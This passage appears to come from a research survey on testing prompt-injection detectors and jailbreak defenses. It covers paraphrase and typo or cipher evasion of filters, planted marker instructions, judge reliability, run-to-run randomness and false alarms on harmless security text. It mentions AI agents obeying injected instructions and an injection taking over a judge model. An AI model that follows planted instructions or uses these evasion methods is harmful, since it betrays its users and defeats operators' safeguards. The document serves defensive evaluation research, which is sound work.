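The rewriting may not have helped the attacker on average. In the full set of 210, 23% of the original injections got past Prompt Guard and worked on the same model, compared with 15% of the rewrites. For ProtectAI, the figures were 29% and 16%. This comparison is rough because the 91 are only part of the full set. An attacker could still use the original wherever it already works, and Biswas expects a stronger rewriting method to do better.

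Biswas suggests that when wording looks innocent to a detector, it also weakens the instruction for the model. Some rewrites may instead have lost the request altogether, in which case the detectors were right to pass them. The study reports no human check that would distinguish between these explanations.

*PromptShield* (2025) also distinguishes getting past a detector from succeeding. It tested 200 injections with an extra line added to each, aimed at the detector. One such line got none of the injections past the detector, and another got 11.4% past. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but notes that a real attack would still have to make the model behind the detector produce the output the attacker wants.

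Rewording doesn't always weaken an attack. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents that work on software projects, tried ten paraphrases of each of two attacks in two places where an agent reads text. All 20 paraphrases worked in one place and all 20 failed in the other, as the originals had, so only the injection's location affected the outcome. The check was small, with one model and one run per paraphrase. The paraphrases kept each attack's goal and weren't selected to avoid a detector, which may be why they were no less effective than the originals.

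### Should a detector flag attacks that fail?

Testers who keep only the variants that work on a live model will discard many real attempts. A detector is meant to recognize injection attempts whether or not they succeed. Text that fails on one model might work on the next one the operator installs, and the operator can learn from a blocked attempt that someone is attacking the system.

Shire and Kim leave an injection's effect on the model out of their benchmark because it depends on the model and the application, which the detector's developer may not control. An attack success rate for the whole system therefore mixes the detector's errors with the model's resistance. It also leaves out false alarms, which Shire and Kim consider a central drawback of using a detector.

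A detector that uses only the incoming text also has little basis for predicting what the model will do. Even with access to the model's internal activations, this is harder than recognizing an injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations reached an AUC of 0.959 to 0.976 for detecting whether the model had read an injection, but only 0.825 to 0.891 for detecting whether the attack had succeeded.

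These are good reasons to keep a faithful paraphrase that the model ignores, but they don't apply to a rewrite that no longer contains a request. A failed attack in real traffic still has an attacker behind it, whereas a generated variant has only the intent its text expresses. Without the request, there is no attempt to detect, and counting the text as a missed attack would penalize a detector for correctly classifying it as harmless.

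Evaluating detectors on attempted attacks rather than working ones can also reverse their ranking. Gupta and Tembey tested five detectors that read a model's internal state, using 2,000 indirect injections on each of two open models. Automatic judges decided that 800 attacks had worked on Qwen3.6 and 569 on Gemma 4. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, so these counts don't estimate how often attacks succeed in practice.

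For each method, Gupta and Tembey calculated one AUC for successful attacks and another for failed ones, using the same 1,000 harmless texts in both. On Qwen3.6, PIShield was the best of the five methods at recognizing failed attacks, with an AUC of 0.898, but the worst on successful ones, with 0.637. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, was the best on successful attacks, with 0.949, but reached only 0.691 on failed ones. The same two methods led on Gemma 4, PIShield on failed attacks and Attention Tracker on successful ones. They adapted all five methods to a common format, so these results are for the adaptations, not the original tools.

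Over all 2,000 attacks, PIShield had the highest AUC on Gemma 4 (0.935), and a classifier based on the work of Dong and colleagues had the highest on Qwen3.6 (0.836). A test that keeps every attempt would therefore rank a different method first on each model, while one that keeps only working attacks would rank Attention Tracker first on both. Testers can avoid building that choice into the test set by keeping every variant whose text still makes the seed's request in its context, and recording separately whether it works on each target model. They can then report the miss rate for all attempts and for the working ones. Testers have to repeat the trials whenever the operator changes the model, but the judgments about intent remain valid as long as the user's task and the trusted sources stay the same.

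## Deciding whether the defense held

Labelled seeds solve the oracle problem for a standalone detector, but not for a whole application. The application returns a paragraph of text or a series of actions, and no list of expected answers covers everything it might reasonably do.

Testers commonly judge whether a defense held by searching the response for a planted marker, searching it for refusal phrases, asking a language model for a verdict, or inspecting what changed in the system. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from jailbreak testing, which checks whether a model gave harmful help, so that evidence applies only partly to injections.

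### Markers and refusal phrases

The simplest check is to inject a request for a fixed string and look for that string in the response. DataRobot's *prompt_injection*, a scoring module for AI agents, gives the agent 0 if the string appears anywhere in the response and 1 if it doesn't. The documentation calls this check "objective and un-foolable".

Refusal-phrase matching checks a response against a list of phrases such as "I cannot help". If the response contains none of them, the tester counts the attack as a success.

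Suppose the planted line in the supplier's email asks the assistant to end its summary with the word "marigold". The two checks can both go wrong:

| Response | Did the defense hold? | Marker check | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | yes | held | failed |
| Refusal that quotes "marigold" | yes | failed | held |
| Summary ending in "marigold" | no | failed | failed |
| "I'm sorry", then a summary ending in "marigold" | no | failed | held |

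Because of the error in the top row, checking for refusal phrases is a poor test for indirect injection. An assistant that ignores the planted line and summarises the email has behaved correctly, but its response contains no refusal.

The marker check makes fewer mistakes, and a tester can find many of them by reading the responses that contain the marker. It can also miss a successful attack when a mutation operator applied to the whole injection misspells the marker, because a model that follows the injection will then print a string that the check doesn't look for. DataRobot's code also gives an empty response the maximum score, so an agent that returned nothing because of a fault would appear to have resisted the attack.

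Phrase matching did badly even at judging jailbreaks, the task it was meant for. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected human ratings of 1,361 responses to forbidden requests, on a scale from 0 (no help to the attacker) to 1. Phrase matching overestimated these ratings by 0.484 on average. Its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so it tended to favor the less effective methods.

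Souly and colleagues traced the error to the fact that the jailbreaks best at stopping a model from refusing also tended to make its answers worse. One published method translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and its developers reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the responses mostly lacked content or were incoherent.

The same problem appears in a much newer study. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into rarely used languages ranked first of the eight attacks under phrase matching, with a 96.0% success rate, and last under a model judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

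### Language models as judges

A model judge can consider what a response says as well as whether it refuses. The judge that Souly and colleagues built decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An incoherent answer therefore scores close to zero even if it contains no refusal. This judge overestimated the human ratings by only 0.012 on average. A tester of injections would need a different rubric, because a rhyming summary isn't harmful information.

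Recent studies disagree about how far to trust such judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic evaluators with human labels on two sets of responses. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The StrongREJECT judge came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. A judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, matched the labels on 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful attacks were also labeled successful by people.

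*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy close to chance for four judges, using 6,642 human-labelled responses. One of them, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, had agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set in Mu's comparison. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on responses to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left a high proportion of responses that the other judge had misclassified. The low accuracy is therefore relevant to a tester who wants to know how many reported successes are real, but it doesn't describe how judges perform on ordinary output. Adding more judges may not help,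 because the paper also found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

Even a good judge can make a strong defense look much weaker than it is. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5.8% of failed ones as successes, which was JADES's error rate on Mu's first set. If 2% of attacks actually succeed, the measured success rate will be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.058, or about 7.5%.

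The error grows if the tester tries many times and stops at the first reported success. With a false-positive rate of 2% per response and independent errors, a judge has a 64% chance of wrongly reporting at least one success in 50 harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this effect in an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

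The judge is itself a language model, and the output it reads may contain the planted instruction. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *AgentDojo* that an injection strong enough to take over the application might also take over the judge.

### Checking what changed in the system

Debenedetti and colleagues avoid model judges by testing agents in simulated workplaces with email, calendars and bank accounts. For each attack, a short program checks the state of the simulation, rather than the wording of the agent's reply, to determine whether the attacker's goal was met. If the goal was to send a security code to an outside address, the program can look for that email.

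A program that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal gives the most direct evidence that an attack worked, but someone has to write a check for every goal, and the check can be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in how AgentDojo measures whether the agent still completes the user's task. One task asks the agent to send an article summary to a colleague, and the check passes only if the colleague's inbox contains exactly one new message. An agent that sends the summary and a second message fails, even though the colleague received the summary. In other tasks, the injection overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could have succeeded. Correcting such faults raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

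A larger error affected Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent calls a tool that the attacker controls. The benchmark added those tools to the small set chosen for each step, whether or not the agent had selected them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%.

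A tester who checks only the final state can also credit a defense for attacks that failed because the model was incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often obey an injection but fail to carry it out. The same attacks could succeed once the operator installs a better model. The tester could find these cases in a log of attempted actions. For attacks that change only the text of a response, like the request for rhyme, the tester still has to judge the text.

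### Maiorano's study of one model without its filter

The choice of check matters especially when a test includes variants, because rewording an attack can change how a model refuses as well as whether it refuses. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) provides an example from July 2026. An earlier study by the same author had found that putting Gemini 2.5 Flash behind a filter of nine text patterns blocked no more attacks than the filter alone. Maiorano then removed the filter to see what the model's own safety training would block.

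The test used 45 attack prompts, called probes. Seven came from the earlier study, 25 were new attacks that matched none of the filter's patterns, and 13 were harmful requests in plain language. Gemini wrote five paraphrases of each probe. Maiorano ran the material five times and kept the requests below the application's rate limit, because the limit had distorted part of the earlier study. The scoring program counted a response as blocked if it contained a listed refusal phrase or the application had cut off the request. It found no blocked responses in 1,430 runs.

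For the 25 new attacks, Maiorano also used PAIR, in which a language model rewrites an attack over several rounds. A model judge scored 125 runs of these variants, and block rates ranged from 56% to 100% depending on the category of attack. The confidence intervals imply that the two categories at 100% contained only ten and five runs.

The two methods scored different texts, so these results don't show that phrase matching missed 56% to 100% of refusals. The PAIR rewrites may have provoked refusals that the original probes and their paraphrases did not. The paper's significance tests have the same weakness because they compare original probes scored by phrase matching with variants scored by the judge. Gemini also wrote the variants, produced the responses, and judged them, and Maiorano acknowledges that the judge may have favored its own model.

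The 0% is hard to interpret even by itself, because the model may have complied every time or declined in words that were not on the list. To find out, someone would have to apply both methods to the same responses, which Maiorano leaves for later work. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence of the error in phrase matching, because they report scoring the same set of responses with their different methods.

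Maiorano's study still shows that a block rate means little without the scoring method. An operator might conclude that the model's safety training was useless after seeing only the 0%, or feel safe without a filter after seeing only the 100%. Maiorano works for Lumytics, which runs the testing platform used in the study, and so has a commercial interest in such tests. The prompts and results are public, but the platform's source code is not.

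### Differences that come from chance

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection* (Selvi, 2024) shows an injection that fails on one attempt and works when the tester repeats it unchanged.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation with 876 harmful requests and four open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a model judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority of five runs 92.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero, which removes the deliberate randomness.

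Some of the variation came from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer in all five runs at a temperature of zero, but the judge's labels still varied across runs for nine of them. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that rephrasing the judge's question can also change its verdict on individual items, even when the judge agrees well with people on average.

In a metamorphic test, variation between runs can produce many violations by itself. Suppose an application blocks the seed and the variant in 80% of runs each. If the tester runs each once, the probability that the results differ is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. In 100 such pairs, the tester would record about 32 violations by chance.

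The tester therefore needs a baseline, which is how often two runs of an identical text disagree. If the application blocks the seed with probability s and the variant with probability v, and the runs are independent, the expected violation rate is

s(1 − v) + v(1 − s) = [s(1 − s) + v(1 − v)] + (s − v)².

The part in square brackets is the average of the seed's baseline and the variant's baseline. Only (s − v)² comes from the rewording. If the application blocks the seed in 80% of runs and the variant in 50%, the violation rate is 50%, of which 41 points come from chance and 9 from the rewording. A tester who repeated only the seed would subtract its baseline of 32 points and attribute the remaining 18 to the rewording, twice the correct amount.

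A tester gets a clearer result by running both texts repeatedly and comparing their block rates, which here differ by 30 points. With 20 runs of each text, the margin of error on that difference is about 28 points, so a tester could barely distinguish it from chance. Using 100 runs of each reduces the margin to about 13 points. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend repeated runs and statistical tests, and note that a relation that holds in a few runs may fail in later ones.

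Repeating a test can also expose some scoring errors. Among the false alarms that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, none caused by different ways of saying "unknown" appeared in more than eight of ten runs. Changing the scoring method may remove such errors altogether. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that models' results varied much less across paraphrased prompts when a model judge scored the answers, so part of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring method.

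Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed at least once, as US government testers have found with injections. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Every request counted as successful at least once under phrase matching, and half did under the model judge.

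A tester who runs a seed once and then tries ten variants isn't making a fair comparison. If every text has a 10% chance of success, the seed has a 10% chance of succeeding in its one run, but there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten variants will succeed. To show that the rewording helped, the tester has to compare the ten variants with ten runs of the unchanged seed.

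## How detectors fare when attacks and harmless texts are varied

Rewording should do the most damage to a filter that searches for fixed phrases, because it checks only wording. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) measured that damage. In a later study, Maiorano removed the same filter to test Gemini's own safety training.

### Paraphrases against a phrase filter

Maiorano built several small test servers with different defenses. One refused any request that matched any of eight text patterns. Another had only budget controls, which cap the length of replies, restrict the choice of model and allow five requests a second from each address. A third combined the two and added controls on tools and leaked credentials. These servers had no language model behind them, so the test measured only the filters.

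The first test used a list of 17 attacks fixed in advance. The phrase filter stopped all eight attacks of the two types it was meant for: six injections or jailbreaks and two attempts to extract the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Maiorano then assembled 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each.

| Type of attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
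|---|---|---|
| Injection and jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System-prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Three other types | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 160 (0%) |
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5 of 300 (2%) |

Testing the filter on a longer fixed list of attacks exposed more of its weakness than paraphrasing did. The filter stopped all 8 relevant attacks on the first list but only 6 of 28 on the second, before any were reworded. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the first is based on vulnerabilities that a scanner reported and the second on blocked requests.

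The 15-point drop for injections and jailbreaks understates how often rewording got attacks past the filter when it had caught the original. The filter blocked six originals, which have 30 paraphrases in total. It blocked only five paraphrases across all the injections and jailbreaks, so at least 25 of those 30 (83%) got through.

That share is high partly because Maiorano told Gemini to keep the intent of each attack but avoid the original's trigger words, which the filter searches for. The experiment confirms that the filter works by keyword, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would defeat it.

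Maiorano checked by hand whether the paraphrases were still attacks, but only for 15 of the 300. Even if all 15 were, a sample that small could miss a loss of intent in up to about a fifth of the full set. Maiorano argues that the results would stay statistically significant unless about 70% of the paraphrases had lost their intent, but that threshold is too high for injections and jailbreaks. If 20 of the 100 paraphrases were harmless and the filter correctly passed them, it blocked 5 of 80 real attacks. The difference from 4 of 20 is then no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08, compared with 0.04 in the paper). The calculation also treats the five paraphrases of one template as independent, which they probably aren't.

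In an earlier run, the two servers with a rate limit appeared to block 98% to 100% of the attacks. That run sent 360 requests in quick succession, and after the first five the rate limit rejected almost all of them, whatever they contained. When Maiorano added a pause of 0.3 seconds between requests, the server with only budget controls blocked nothing, and the server with all the defenses blocked exactly as much as the phrase filter alone. Tests with many variants are especially prone to this error because they send so many requests.

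Budget controls blocked 0 of 60 original attacks and 0 of 300 paraphrases. Maiorano concludes that they resist paraphrasing because their block rate did not fall, but a defense that lets every request through can never break an invariance relation. The test also contained only attacks, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored perfectly.

### Misspelled and disguised prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, did include harmless texts. They tested 13 guardrail models, which screen prompts for unsafe content, and a general-purpose model with two different sets of instructions, for a total of 15 entries. Screening for unsafe content is a different task from detecting injections. Unsafe prompts, such as requests for dangerous information, can leave the model's instructions alone, and some injections, such as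 a planted request for a rhyming summary, contain nothing unsafe. The study therefore provides evidence of how these classifiers react to altered text, but not of how many injections they miss.

The test used 100 plainly unsafe requests from a public collection and 100 safe ones, all in English. Bassani and Sanchez altered both sets with typos (one in each keyword), camouflaged keywords, and ciphers that encode the whole prompt. They also wrote a veiled version of each unsafe request by hand, because they found that automatic methods often changed the meaning.

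Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B was the most downloaded of these models in February 2025. It missed 1 of the 100 unsafe requests in their original form and between 6 and 13 when they contained typos, depending on the kind of typo. Bassani and Sanchez found that it missed 20 of the requests with at least one of the five kinds of typo. The model also missed 32 of the veiled requests.

Some other models fared worse. Meta's smaller Llama Guard 3 1B missed 3 of the original requests and 44 when each had its most damaging typo, while misses by Google's Shield Gemma 9B rose from 28 to 48. IBM's Granite Guardian 3 2B seemed immune, missing one request in its original form and none with typos or camouflaged keywords.

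### The same changes on safe prompts

The results on safe prompts explain that apparent immunity. The table shows error rates averaged over the five kinds of typo, six kinds of camouflage and three ciphers.

| Change | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: safe flagged | Granite Guardian 3 2B: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian 3 2B: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
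| Typos | 9% | below 1% | 0% | 47% |
| Camouflaged keywords | 9% | 5% | 0% | 59% |
| Ciphers | 82% | 17% | 14% | 76% |

Depending on the kind of typo, Granite Guardian flagged between 40% and 62% of the misspelled safe prompts. With the most damaging kind, it caught every unsafe prompt and flagged 62% of the safe ones, a gap of 38 points. On the same typos, Llama Guard caught 87% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 2% of the safe ones, a gap of 85 points. A test with only unsafe prompts would have ranked Granite Guardian first, although Llama Guard was much better at telling the two sets apart.

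Ciphers produced the most extreme results. The larger Granite Guardian 3 model (8B) flagged every prompt in one cipher, safe or unsafe, and passed every prompt in another. A test that used only attacks would have reported a detection rate of 100% for the first cipher and 0% for the second, although the model didn't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones in either.

An operator could reasonably block all encoded text, since, as Bassani and Sanchez acknowledge, users may have no reason to disguise a safe request. This reasoning doesn't apply to typos, which ordinary users make often, though seldom in every keyword. Whether a false alarm on an altered text matters therefore depends on how often the application receives harmless texts with that alteration.

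Bassani and Sanchez also tested the four Granite Guardian models on a published jailbreak, a set of templates that wrap a request in layers of fiction. Three of the models caught every unsafe request in the original templates. Those three also flagged every safe request in several of the templates, which suggests that they were reacting to the template. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the templates while keeping their logic. With the most damaging rewrite for each request, the four models missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe requests. Bassani and Sanchez say the likely explanation is that the models had seen the original jailbreak or something similar during training.

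This result shows why varied tests are useful, because the original templates alone would have made the models look robust. But Bassani and Sanchez tested only the filters, so they did not establish that the rewritten jailbreak still works on a language model. Nor did they establish this for attacks altered with typos or ciphers. They note that most language models can read such text, but a particular model may not.

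The sample is also only 100 requests, so a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points. Because the requests were so plainly unsafe, Bassani and Sanchez expect models to do worse on subtler ones. They caution that the test can reveal a weakness in a model but can't certify that it is robust.

### Disguised attacks in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim applied several of these ideas to injection detectors in their benchmark, PIDS-Bench. They trained three detectors, which were a simple model that weighs words and word pairs and two classifiers based on the language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They trained each one five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They also tested four released models, two of which are general safety filters.

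| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security texts flagged | Reformatted harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based model | 0.966 | 97% | 41% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 99% | 47% | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 99% | 38% | 81% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 91% | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97% | 80% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 32% | 15% | 33% |
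| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 48% | 18% | 22% |

The disguised attacks are 405 injections with altered or hidden characters. Most detectors did no worse on them than on ordinary attacks. ProtectAI's classifier caught 91% of the disguised attacks and 86% of all attacks in the ordinary test, while DeBERTa-PI caught 97% and 94%, respectively. Among the released models, only Prompt Guard 2 did clearly worse on the disguised attacks, catching 32% of them compared with 37% of all attacks in the ordinary test.

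Shire and Kim trained their own three detectors on data containing the same families of character change as the test data, so these high scores show that the detectors had learned to handle familiar changes but are not evidence of robustness to new disguises. Shire and Kim acknowledge this and leave open how the detectors would handle changes absent from training, such as a paraphrase that alters the sentence and not just its characters.

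The comparison also lacks seed-variant pairs. PIDS-Bench compares disguised attacks with a general pool of attacks, which may be harder or easier to recognize for other reasons. Suppose the 405 disguised attacks were unusually blatant, and a detector would have caught 99% of them in plain text. If it caught 91% of them in disguise and 86% of the general pool, it would appear to do better on disguised attacks, even though the disguise lowered its detection rate by eight percentage points.

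Finally, all 405 texts are attacks. A detector that treated strange characters as proof of an injection would catch every one, just as Granite Guardian caught every misspelled request. Shire and Kim did not make the same character changes to harmless texts, so their test can't rule out that a detector works this way.

### Harmless texts about security

Shire and Kim's main contribution is a set of 1,472 harmless texts chosen or written to resemble injections in topic and vocabulary. They found 872 of them by searching three public collections of conversations and instructions for prompts about security, system prompts or the behavior of language models. They wrote the other 600 themselves, including security lessons, technical documentation and role-play.

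The DeBERTa-v3 classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of the security-related ones from public collections and 48% of those written for the test. DistilBERT flagged 46% and 48% of the same two security-related sets. A developer who saw only the F1 score would not have known about these false positives.

Mislabeled texts don't explain these rates. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 200 texts, and they agreed on whether a text was harmless in 199 cases. The second reviewer did not see the original labels or any detector's output. The first reviewer had doubts about three texts.

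A different threshold wouldn't help much either. Shire and Kim searched the full range and found no threshold for any of their three detectors that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the public prompts. The lowest false-alarm rates at that F1 were 23% for DeBERTa-v3, 24% for the word-based model and 28% for DistilBERT. In one training run of DeBERTa-v3, 32% of the harmless texts scored 0.9 or more, so these false alarms were not borderline cases.

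A prompt's form mattered as well as its topic. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59% of the public prompts that used an explicit instruction, such as to play a role or run a script, and 25% of the rest. This pattern also held within a single collection. But some difference between collections remained after Shire and Kim accounted for form.

A simple set of hand-written rules, included for comparison, caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless security texts. The rules raised no false alarms on ordinary prompts, so measuring false alarms only on those prompts would have suggested that the rules seldom flag harmless text.

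False alarms weigh more heavily in use than in a balanced benchmark because attacks are rare. Let r be the share of incoming texts that are attacks, c the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are justified is

r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f).

If one text in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 98% of attacks but also flags 1.2% of harmless texts, about 8% of its alarms are correct. Shire and Kim calculate 7% for DeBERTa-v3 at its tuned threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 31%, the rate for public security prompts, the share falls to about 0.3%.

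This rate applies only to an application whose harmless traffic is all of this kind. That might be nearly true of a security help desk, but not of a recipe assistant. Shire and Kim therefore use their figures to measure sensitivity to this material, not to predict how any product will perform.

### Words typical of attacks

An earlier test set, NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024), isolates vocabulary more deliberately. Li and Liu looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in injection datasets than in harmless ones. A language model and three people with security experience removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts around the remaining trigger words, 113 each with one, two and three of them. Li and Liu reviewed every text by hand.

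They measured false alarms on NotInject and detection on attacks from two other benchmarks:

| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI, second version | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

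Prompt Guard caught the most attacks, but it also flagged all but three of the 339 harmless texts in NotInject. Because all the texts in NotInject are harmless, a detector that passes everything would score 100%, and Llama Guard 3 came near that score while missing 72% of attacks. It is therefore misleading for Li and Liu to describe the 56.6% of texts that ProtectAI's classifier passed as close to random guessing.

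NotInject also has no seeds. GPT-4o-mini wrote each text from scratch, so no sentence has a version that differs only in replacing the trigger word with a neutral one, and something other than the trigger word could have caused a false alarm.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) offers some indirect evidence by reporting newer safety filters' false alarms at each of the three difficulty levels. The Granite filter flagged 2 of the 113 texts with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three. Across the same levels, Qwen3Guard's count rose from zero to four and Llama Guard 4's from zero to three. Trigger words may still mislead newer filters, but far less than they misled the first Prompt Guard. Like Bassani and Sanchez's models, however, most of these filters screen for unsafe content in general. Llama Guard 3's result suggests that such filters can have few false alarms because they rarely react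 to injections.

Shire and Kim found that terms such as "disregard" and "instructions" counted strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack in their word-based model, whose weights anyone can inspect. Words for overriding instructions also appeared in 23% of the harmless prompts they took from public collections, so vocabulary typical of attacks is also common in legitimate questions about security.

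The harmless texts in a benchmark may be too few or too ordinary to reveal this problem. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a component that compares new texts with known attacks while allowing for synonyms. Adding it raised F1 on the deepset data from 0.033 to 0.378 and caused no new false alarms among the 56 harmless texts. On NotInject, it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 of 339. If it caused new false alarms at the same rate on the deepset data, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in 56 texts.

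### Harmless texts in another format

Formatting can also cause false alarms. Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of their harmless security texts in three ways each: wrapping the text in a data format that software tools use, padding it with other text, and putting an official-sounding instruction in front of it. Their own three detectors had an average false-alarm rate of about 80% on the reformatted texts, compared with 38% to 47% on the full set of security texts.

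The rise is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain because Shire and Kim do not give a separate rate for those 333 texts before reformatting. No independent reviewers checked that the texts were still harmless afterward. The official-sounding prefix is the most doubtful change, since untrusted text that poses as an operator's instruction could reasonably count as an injection. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 92% of the texts with such a prefix, but it also flagged 80% of the padded texts and 72% of those in the data format, both far above 38%.

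Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, avoided doubtful labels by collecting harmless texts from the applications themselves. AgentDojo (a simulated workplace) and τ-bench (simulated customer service) supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Every output is harmless because no attacker had planted anything in it.

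Fifteen detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of these harmless outputs. ProtectAI's second classifier flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of the AgentDojo outputs and 67% of the τ-bench outputs. An operator who tested it only on web pages and emails would have underestimated how often it raises false alarms on outputs like these. The ranking of detectors by false alarms was fairly similar in the two simulations (a rank correlation of 0.67), which suggests that the problem stems from the detectors rather than from one dataset.

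False alarms also accumulate over a task. An AgentDojo task needs three or four tool outputs on average, and Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of them. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have blocked 60% of the tasks. One flagged output only confirmed that a password had been updated, and PIGuard gave it the maximum score of 1.00.

Liu then ran a paired test on harmless texts. Removing the field names that label each value in an AgentDojo output reduced PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% on one set of outputs, and PIGuard still caught nearly three quarters of the injections. Removing tables, links and other markup from the introductory pages of software projects reduced the rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Because the remaining text was unchanged, the formatting must have caused most of those false alarms.

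Removing the field names lowered the scores of harmless texts, but it did little to help PIGuard separate them from attacks at a strict threshold. When Liu reset the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections in the original format and 3.0% without the field names.

Placing a known attack in a new format can hide it too. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench outputs, but only as parts of short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Training on an attack's words gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar, but with only nine unseen instructions, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

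### Training against false alarms

Developers can reduce false alarms by adding harmless texts to the training data, but the same caution applies as when training on attack variants. Li and Liu first tried to improve InjecGuard's detection by adding 435 examples in formats such as tables, web pages and log files. The share of attacks caught rose from 70% to 76%, but false alarms on NotInject also rose from 25% to 36%.

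Li and Liu then fed the model every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it wrongly flagged, since a lone word can't be an attack. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using those words and retrained the model from scratch with these texts included. False alarms on NotInject fell to 13%, while detection rose slightly to 77%.

The same language model wrote both the new training texts and NotInject by building sentences around suspicious words, so the training texts closely resemble NotInject even though they did not come from it. Li, Liu and colleagues later published the final version of this work as *PIGuard* (2025). Liu measured a false-alarm rate of 29.5% on AgentDojo outputs, which suggests that the remedy worked on a narrower range of texts than the NotInject result implied.

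To test this kind of transfer, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless texts about security to the training data and retrained both of their neural classifiers. These texts resembled the 600 they wrote for the test, but none appeared in it.

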